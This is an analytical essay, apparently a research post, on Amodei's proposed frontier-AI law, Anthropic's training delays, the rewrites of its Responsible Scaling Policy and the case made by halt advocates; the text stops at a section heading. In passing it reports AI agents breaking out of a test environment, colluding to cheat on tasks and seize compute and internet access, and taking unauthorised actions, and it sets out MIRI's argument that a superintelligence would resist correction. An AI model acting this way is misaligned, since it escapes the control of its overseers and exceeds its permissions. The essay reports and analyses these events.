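On 30 November Amodei moved from steps to legislation. He proposed five elements that any effective law on frontier AI should contain. Lifland quotes much of the wording, and in substance they are:

1. Companies must assess the risks of each new frontier model whenever they begin to train it or start to use it internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
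2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, who judge whether its safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
4. A company must observe a waiting period after developing a significantly more capable model.
5. Companies must pace the frontier. Amodei favours "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match.

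The government would also be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In June, Amodei had described such a power over deployment, comparing it to the approval aircraft need before they carry passengers. He now explicitly extended it to training and to use within the company. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the two models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a regulator who could act only on releases would have had no authority over it.

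This change brings Amodei closer to the halt advocates than his remarks about pausing suggest. Under his proposal, a US agency could legally order a company to stop a training run if it followed a defined procedure and showed a risk from that particular model. It could not stop the whole field as a precaution, but a government with this power and the staff to use it would have part of what it needs to enforce a wider halt.

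The newest idea in the list is a waiting period, which Amodei would start at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his nuclear reactor analogy, in which the waiting period is "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Staff could continue their research with the previous model during the wait, so Gould and Bostock expect it to delay ASI by months, not years.

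The rule's effect depends largely on which models it covers. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but companies increasingly improve their models in small, frequent steps, and could argue that no single step was significant. Lifland assumed in his estimates that the rule would cover every small improvement, and described this as generous. If Congress wrote the law loosely, the loop could run almost as fast as before.

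Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, whether or not anyone can show that a particular model is dangerous. Amodei's thresholds require someone to judge whether safety has improved enough, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, since he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

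Amodei wants this law to be a minimum. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it follows every rule. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. These positions expose Anthropic to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which is some evidence that the proposal isn't only meant to prevent tougher rules.

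The list contains no international agreement. Amodei still supports his September step on coordination with China, but Lifland notes that little of the November essay concerns other countries. A US law along these lines would apply to the American companies at the frontier but not to Chinese developers. Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also asks Congress to pass three bills on advanced chips.

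### What Anthropic has done without a law

Amodei also announced that Anthropic already observes a 14-day waiting period for any new model that "advances the frontier". The waiting period rules out only research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so the company can use the new model for safety research straight away, which is presumably intended. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the waiting period a small first step.

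Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. A company that waited longer than its rivals would put only itself at a disadvantage, which is why he wants a law. The short period suggests how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept on its own.

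Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before starting. Most of the extra time was for improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Staff moved to security and monitoring, and Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that the company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

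Some readers again read too much into this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes as a pause what Amodei had called a delay. The passage it quotes calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic has not given up that much, though, because its other research continued and the next model may arrive much less than six weeks late.

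One commenter asked whether the delay was real. A company that has just finished pretraining one set of models might turn to refining them anyway, and could describe an ordinary gap in its schedule as restraint. Amodei's account alone can't settle this. METR's staff inside Anthropic are in a better position to find out, and a report from them on how the company used its computing power in November and December would be stronger evidence than an essay.

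ControlAI predicted in June that the companies would change little in practice. By Amodei's account, Anthropic has since delayed a training run, let in outside evaluators and restricted its own use of new models, so the prediction was too pessimistic. The changes are small, however, and Anthropic can reverse the waiting period or resume training whenever it chooses. ControlAI also expected that Amodei might say less against a pause, but he has continued to reject one plainly, which at least makes him harder to accuse of vagueness.

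## Anthropic's promises to stop under certain conditions

Anthropic rejects a general pause, but it has said since 2023 that it would stop under certain conditions. Its clearest promise, made that September, was to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a much narrower one.

### The promise to sound the alarm

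The idea goes back to Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The company did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

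If the pessimistic case turned out true, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques could not work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If the problem was only nearly unsolvable, people might instead work together on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

This is very close to what halt advocates now want from the company. Anthropic promised to speak, and the promise did not depend on what its rivals were doing. But it was vague about when the promise would apply. It wrote that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It did not set a test or name anyone who would decide, though it said it would soon make more exact commitments about when it would build more capable models.

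### How the 2023 policy worked

Those commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect that September. The company sorted models by what they could do into AI safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models before it could protect them properly.

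Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the information it could give about biological weapons, for example, was either available elsewhere or too unreliable to be much use. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and that even a state could steal it only at significant expense. The company could release the model only if experts had spent dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it and failed.

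Anthropic also needed to notice the danger in time. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model would need about six times more effective compute to get from there to the real threshold. Even if a model passed the warning level just after one test, its effective compute would have grown only fourfold by the next test, so it would still be below the threshold.

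Anthropic promised to pause training and study the model if a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready. If the warning was right, training could not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock it down and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so. It allowed for an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

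This was a promise to pause unilaterally, but only while the safeguards were missing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, also describes it as a commitment to pause. But Anthropic's board could change the policy, and so drop the promise, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance.

### Changes before the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy three times before rewriting it. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and removed one for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. The 2023 policy had required level 3 safeguards for such models, but Anthropic now thought that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for them. If a model reached that point, the company would instead test it further and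 speed up its work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin. It admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct steps. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for level 3, so that it no longer had to protect models from employees with access to the systems that handle them. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by outsiders was the larger danger.

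That same month, Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for the first time. It was unsure whether its models had reached the biological weapons threshold, so it assumed they had as a precaution. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Since they were ready, Anthropic did not have to pause. This is the best evidence that the policy worked, because the threshold had led the company to prepare protections before it needed them.

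The next thresholds would have been much harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set them for models that could substantially help a state develop such weapons, or dramatically speed up AI progress. For a model that sped up progress, Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to stop thieves working for a state. It had promised not to train such models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to pause if it could not provide that security.

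By then Anthropic had also widened the exception for rivals. It might lower its own safeguards and carry on if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to be open about the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

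### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company recommends for the whole industry. The strictest requirements are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

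Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until there is a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is no longer significant. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. These could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, probably caused by automated research.

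Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which may well be the usual situation, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. But any company is always free to pause, and the 2023 promise was meant to require Anthropic to pause in some cases.

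Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post published with the new policy. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

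In 2023 Anthropic hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help. That had not happened, and Anthropic thought that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

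### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promises to stop under certain conditions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that people had relied on these promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Under the policy's 2025 version, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Now, he points out, Anthropic may be the first to pass it.

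Some Anthropic staff had described the policy as a firm commitment, though the company's defenders can say that it always reserved the right to change it. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic later said it might not be able to achieve that kind of protection alone.

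Habryka also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he considers unworkable. He wants the company to stop and campaign for a pause, but not because of an old promise it made by mistake. He objects that Anthropic benefited from the promise while it lasted, and he thinks it should be held accountable for breaking it.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change from inside Anthropic, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge a revision on its merits. He writes that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. That rule is sensible for most company policies but poorly suited to a promise to pause. A company would have to keep such a promise when it was behind schedule, its rivals were catching up and its staff had persuasive reasons to continue. If persuasive reasons are enough to release the company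 from its promise, outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

The critics also say that Anthropic weakened its promises as it got closer to having to keep them, and the dates support them. Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard in the month it first had to meet it. On 10 February 2026 it said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of the thresholds, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, because it required level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The next threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress, could have forced one. Anthropic acknowledged that it acted early, writing that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach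 these higher levels". Mowshowitz gives it credit for this, since the alternative was to break the promise when it came due.

Anthropic's main reply is that stopping alone would not make the world safer. That may be correct, but it does not show that the company kept its word, because Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and refused then to use them as an excuse. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote more directly, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad," but he insisted that the new commitments still carried some weight.

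### What would make Anthropic stop now

Amodei has also made two general statements outside the policy about when Anthropic would do more. In January 2026 he said that much stronger action might be justified if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In November he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

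The November promise is broader than anything in the current policy because it does not depend on what rivals do. It is also easier to avoid, because Anthropic will continue until it stops believing that safety is possible, and Amodei has not said what would change his mind. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic said it should assume that safety might be nearly unsolvable until it had good evidence otherwise.

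The company's response to its own accidents suggests how hard that might be. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company then paused outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training has since resumed, with better monitoring. Anthropic was willing to stop some work alone, though no rule clearly forced it to. But it treated the incidents as engineering problems it could fix, and it may have been right. It could treat almost any failure that way, up to one that was too large to fix. A promise to stop would mean more if Anthropic named in advance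 a result that would count against its belief, such as repeated failure to train deception out of a model.

The thresholds in the policy are more specific, but Anthropic has had trouble defining them. In April it clarified that the threshold for accelerating research refers to a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, which would be easier to double. In July it added that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This does not settle whether the company has reached the threshold, because the policy compares progress with a period before AI contributed much to research, but it suggests that the definitions could soon matter.

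Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks properly and can go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. If Anthropic uses that argument and judges that the risk across the industry is high, it must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This keeps part of the 2025 promise to make the case to the government, but Anthropic could meet the reporting requirement while doing little advocacy.

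Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and shows the full version to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk themselves, Anthropic must have an independent expert review it. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They are free to publish their disagreements but, like the embedded evaluators, cannot make Anthropic stop.

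## Why halt advocates want Anthropic to speak

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. MIRI already believes this about superintelligence built with present methods, and it wants governments to stop every developer. MIRI's case for a halt does not depend on anything about Anthropic, so advocates need further arguments to show that Anthropic in particular should call for one. Those arguments concern what such a call could achieve, and some of them hold even if MIRI is too pessimistic.

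### Why MIRI thinks no developer is careful enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes the book's central claim, which applies to any developer, including Anthropic, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

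The argument begins with the fact that developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model is aiming at. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider this closer to alchemy than to science. Because training only rewards what a model does, a model can behave well throughout and still end up with aims that its developers never intended. Developers can notice and correct this in a weak model, but a superintelligence would have reason to resist correction and would be clever enough to succeed. It would use the world's energy and materials for its own ends and kill everyone as a side effect, so developers could not learn from the mistake.

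MIRI doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment in time. When it explained its 2023 strategy, it said that people understood far too little about how to align such systems, and that most of the field either worked on other problems or assumed the hardest ones away. Soares had also written in 2020 that MIRI's own research programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

If MIRI is right, Anthropic's greater care would not help, since even the most careful developer uses the methods that MIRI thinks will fail.

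The difficult step in the argument is from "nobody can check the model's aims" to "everyone will die". Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found that its case depends on matters nobody has settled. The events of 2026 support the early steps better than the last one. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to OpenAI's runaway agents, which worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain computing resources and internet access. Training had produced this behaviour even though nobody wanted it. But people could stop those agents, so the incident isn't evidence of what would happen with agents that nobody could stop.

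People can favour a halt without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and many people would close an industry over a smaller risk. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks there is little risk that a halt would be permanent. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

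A rough calculation supports her for short halts. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Even if AI would otherwise have prevented all those deaths, a one-year halt would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A twenty-year halt would have to lower the risk by 15 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10 per cent. AI will not end all death immediately, so the real thresholds are lower. Still, anyone who wants decades of delay must either be more pessimistic than Hubinger, as MIRI is, or also count the people who would never be born.

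### What each group wants stopped

MIRI wants a halt to last until people understand AI systems drastically better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. It admits that regulators would find it hard to tell when that point had come. Yudkowsky and Soares go further than some of their colleagues. They think people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment, which could take a very long time. In TIME magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty.

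PauseAI's proposed pause could be shorter than MIRI's, because it would end once binding international safety standards were in place. Governments might agree on those standards long before scientists understood superintelligence well enough to satisfy MIRI.

Read literally, ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would let developers keep improving weaker models. But ControlAI regards recursive self-improvement as the fastest route to superintelligence, so the ban would have to cover some of the research Anthropic does today. Amadori, a ControlAI staff member, writes in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment.

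The Future of Life Institute has made the demand aimed most directly at Anthropic. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. He is asking Anthropic to act before any law exists, which the other groups' main demands do not require.

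Calling for a halt could mean a fairly modest sacrifice for Anthropic or an enormous one, depending on the proposal. Anthropic could support ControlAI's ban and keep selling models like its current ones, perhaps for years. But MIRI's halt would end the training of new frontier models, on which Anthropic's share price depends.

### If you believe it, say it

The simplest argument for speaking is honesty. When Semafor asked Yudkowsky whether his alarming book might put people off, he replied, "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening". MIRI, which has a policy of candour, wrote that its own policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, though every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

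Connor Leahy and Gabe developed the argument in an essay they wrote soon after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director, and Gabe also works there. They kept meeting investors, politicians and safety researchers who said that stopping AI would be wonderful but was infeasible, so they would advocate something feasible instead. These people thought that nobody would listen to them about that if they asked for too much, so they would choose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

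Leahy and Gabe reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They also think it is a terrible strategy. People who defend the strategy often appeal to the Overton window, the range of policies someone can support without seeming extreme. Leahy and Gabe answer that "YOU ARE the Overton window", because what experts are willing to say largely determines what seems extreme. When they asked for a stop, people often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They blame this partly on researchers who praised responsible scaling policies in public and said only in private that all progress should stop. They add that Amodei used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

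Halt advocates expect people who speak out to lose influence at first, and say those people should be honest even if they think honesty makes disaster more likely. They hope that one candid statement will make the next one easier. For example, a large funder of safety research might say that AI progress should stop, safety staff at the companies might repeat it, and then company leaders who agree might say so too.

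One reader of the essay gave an example of what Leahy and Gabe meant. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman kept to that subject in his answer. Another witness, Gary Marcus, said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The reader added that Amodei had implied on a podcast that the chance of disaster was between 10 and 25 per cent, but had not given the Senate that estimate either.

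Other readers objected that people may keep quiet about a halt because they don't want one. This objection is especially relevant to Amodei, who says that stopping would be undesirable as well as infeasible. If he believes that, honesty requires him to say so, and candour can't require anyone to ask for something they think is bad.

It does apply to how Anthropic describes the danger. Hubinger wrote in September that he believed the company was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks stressed that he was not speaking for the company. If Anthropic took Leahy and Gabe's advice, it would say such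 things itself, prominently, to legislators and investors.

Soares thinks it has often failed to. In a comment that Amadori quotes, he accused Amodei of "softpedaling" in his June essay on policy, which had five large sections on benefits and on keeping democracies ahead, and one throwaway line on losing control of AI. A reader defended Amodei by pointing out that he also called for binding audits and a power to block dangerous models. Those are serious proposals, but a senator could read the essay without learning that Anthropic's head of alignment science thinks AI may well kill everyone.

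### What moderates reply

A speaker who makes extreme demands can lose influence over rules that governments might actually adopt. One of Leahy and Gabe's critics drew a comparison with the minimum wage, arguing that someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if they think $15 has a chance and don't deny wanting $20. Another critic, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought no social movement would have got anywhere if it had refused to compromise.

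Anthropic has more policy influence to lose than MIRI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, still counts the company's policy influence in its favour and describes commercial success as extremely useful for that influence. Amodei is asking Congress for waiting periods, embedded evaluators and a power to block models. If he also asked for a worldwide halt, opponents could treat those requests as the first step towards one. If the requests then failed, the public would have lost real protections for the sake of a demand that no government was about to grant.

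This is a good reason to campaign for the smaller thing but a weaker reason to keep quiet about the larger one, as the wage example shows. Holden Karnofsky, who later helped rewrite Anthropic's scaling policy, spoke publicly about both in 2023. He was promoting such policies from outside the company when several people asked him to say publicly whether he wanted a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a partial pause. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. His candour evidently did not stop Anthropic from hiring him later, though few people are so well connected.

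Another reply is that the movement needs both radicals and moderates. Researchers who study protest describe a radical flank effect, in which extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable. On this view, MIRI should demand a halt so that Anthropic can win a waiting period. This might suit everyone, but only while the moderates don't attack the radicals. When Amodei says a halt is infeasible and undesirable, he protects his own proposal but weakens MIRI's.

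### Can calling a halt infeasible make it so?

Halt advocates think those remarks are themselves harmful. A treaty becomes feasible when enough governments expect others to join, and governments form those expectations partly by listening to experts. If the AI company best known for caution tells them that nobody can stop, a minister who might have pursued a treaty has a respectable reason not to. Other developers can quote the company too. Leahy and Gabe say that companies racing to build AI regularly used the safety community's moderation against them.

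The issue is more pressing because diplomats cannot negotiate a treaty in the last month before they need it, and legislators rarely pass a law that nobody has discussed. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a post from 2025, asks whether alignment might need ten to thirty years of research that more staff could not speed up, and whether Anthropic's culture is prepared for a pause that long. If such a pause is a real possibility, Anthropic ought to be preparing the public for it now. Someone who thinks it is too early to stop could still name the conditions under which the world should, and begin asking governments to agree to them. But a campaign that seems premature could alienate people who would have supported a halt later.

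Anthropic's statements could affect the feasibility of a pause by changing how willing American politicians, and perhaps the public, are to try one. But they cannot make a secret training run easier to find, and they would have much less effect in Beijing than in Washington. So Amodei's forecast is partly self-fulfilling, but his critics cannot assume it would be false if he stopped repeating it.

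### What Coxon and Benton said on leaving

People tend to believe a warning when the speaker gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He gave up a good deal, though he had worked there for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI.

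The same reasoning applies to Anthropic on a far larger scale. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and a company that gives a warning and then releases a better model does little to reassure them. If Anthropic asked for a law that would stop its own next model, they would find it much harder to call the warning marketing. But they might suspect Anthropic, as one of the leading companies, of wanting a halt to stop rivals from overtaking it. Nvidia already accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that keep competitors out. To be believed, Anthropic would have to support a halt that clearly hurt its own interests.

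Coxon objected to the race more than to anyone's conduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he did not call the safety work at either company fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure around it. He believed that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's did, but were trying to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. In extracts from his post published in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he calls this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

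Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the researcher had offered no evidence of wrongdoing and no legislation to support. She was right about the evidence, but he did have some idea of a remedy. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down, and he warned that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban is close to what PauseAI wants, but he presented it as something the world might need. He appealed directly to other researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions".

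His post also made it easier for other people to speak. Hubinger and Marks confirmed publicly that people at Anthropic believe AI could cause human extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had asked for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had already made people more receptive. Politicians are much less likely to be ridiculed for talking about extinction if they can quote the people building the technology. Advocates infer that a statement from Anthropic itself could protect them far more than one from a junior researcher. It could also help staff at other companies, who could then ask their own leaders why they had not said the same.

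Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and he wrote about it sooner than he had planned because of Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person, which he thinks could come within a couple of years. He says that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building. He thinks that competition pushes every frontier company, not just Anthropic, to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

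But he did not ask for a halt. He wrote that merely holding progress at its present pace could be a win, but that the political will and legal cover for companies to restrain themselves together were missing. He doubted the will would appear while outsiders could not see what was happening inside the companies, so he wanted them to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety practices. Amodei proposed something similar the next day.

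Most halt advocates want insiders to ask for a halt so that governments find the will to impose one, but Benton wants outsiders to see the danger for themselves first. If he is right, Anthropic could do more for a future halt by opening its records than by calling for one, though it could do both. Advocates can fairly cite Coxon and Benton on how frightened Anthropic's researchers are, but neither man asked the company to call for an international halt.

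### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of scientists, writers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, which might slip out of control or put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. In its announcement that day, FLI quoted a different ending, about curbing the company's political influence.

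METR's findings support the charge of racing, and so does Anthropic's filing for its share offering. In a passage FLI quotes from the filing, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. FLI also points out that Anthropic would not support a major California AI safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that experts criticised a federal bill Anthropic had drafted for weakening states' powers. The word "quietly" is unfair, however, because Anthropic published its reasons the same day it gave up its promise to pause in February.

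The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, Leahy and chief executive Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the leaders of PauseAI, and Aguirre and Max Tegmark of FLI. Almost all the leaders of the campaign for a halt signed this text about Anthropic, which contains no request for a halt or for Anthropic to call for one.

The other signatories suggest why. They include Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI development; Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted predictions that AI will destroy humanity. They can agree that Anthropic's behaviour does not match its warnings while disagreeing completely about whether the warnings are true. If the drafters had demanded a halt, they would probably have lost several of them.

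Leahy, who had once condemned people for asking only for what seemed feasible, thus put his name to a compromise. This was not dishonest, because he says openly and often that he wants superintelligence banned. But Amodei could defend a campaign for waiting periods in the same way, if he came to think a halt was desirable and said so.

The statement may also have weakened the advocates' case with Anthropic's leaders. Its signatories condemn the company partly because it warns of a danger and keeps building, and they single it out from rivals that are in the same race but present themselves less as guardians of safety. Anthropic could answer that criticism by slowing down or by asking governments to stop everyone, but it would be much easier to warn less.

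## How much time safety needs, and what a slowdown would buy

Amodei and the halt advocates agree that safety research needs more time than it is getting. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. MIRI wants a halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, with no set length. The AI Futures Project estimates that the steps Anthropic has taken so far would gain a few weeks at most.

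### A year or two, many years, or no date

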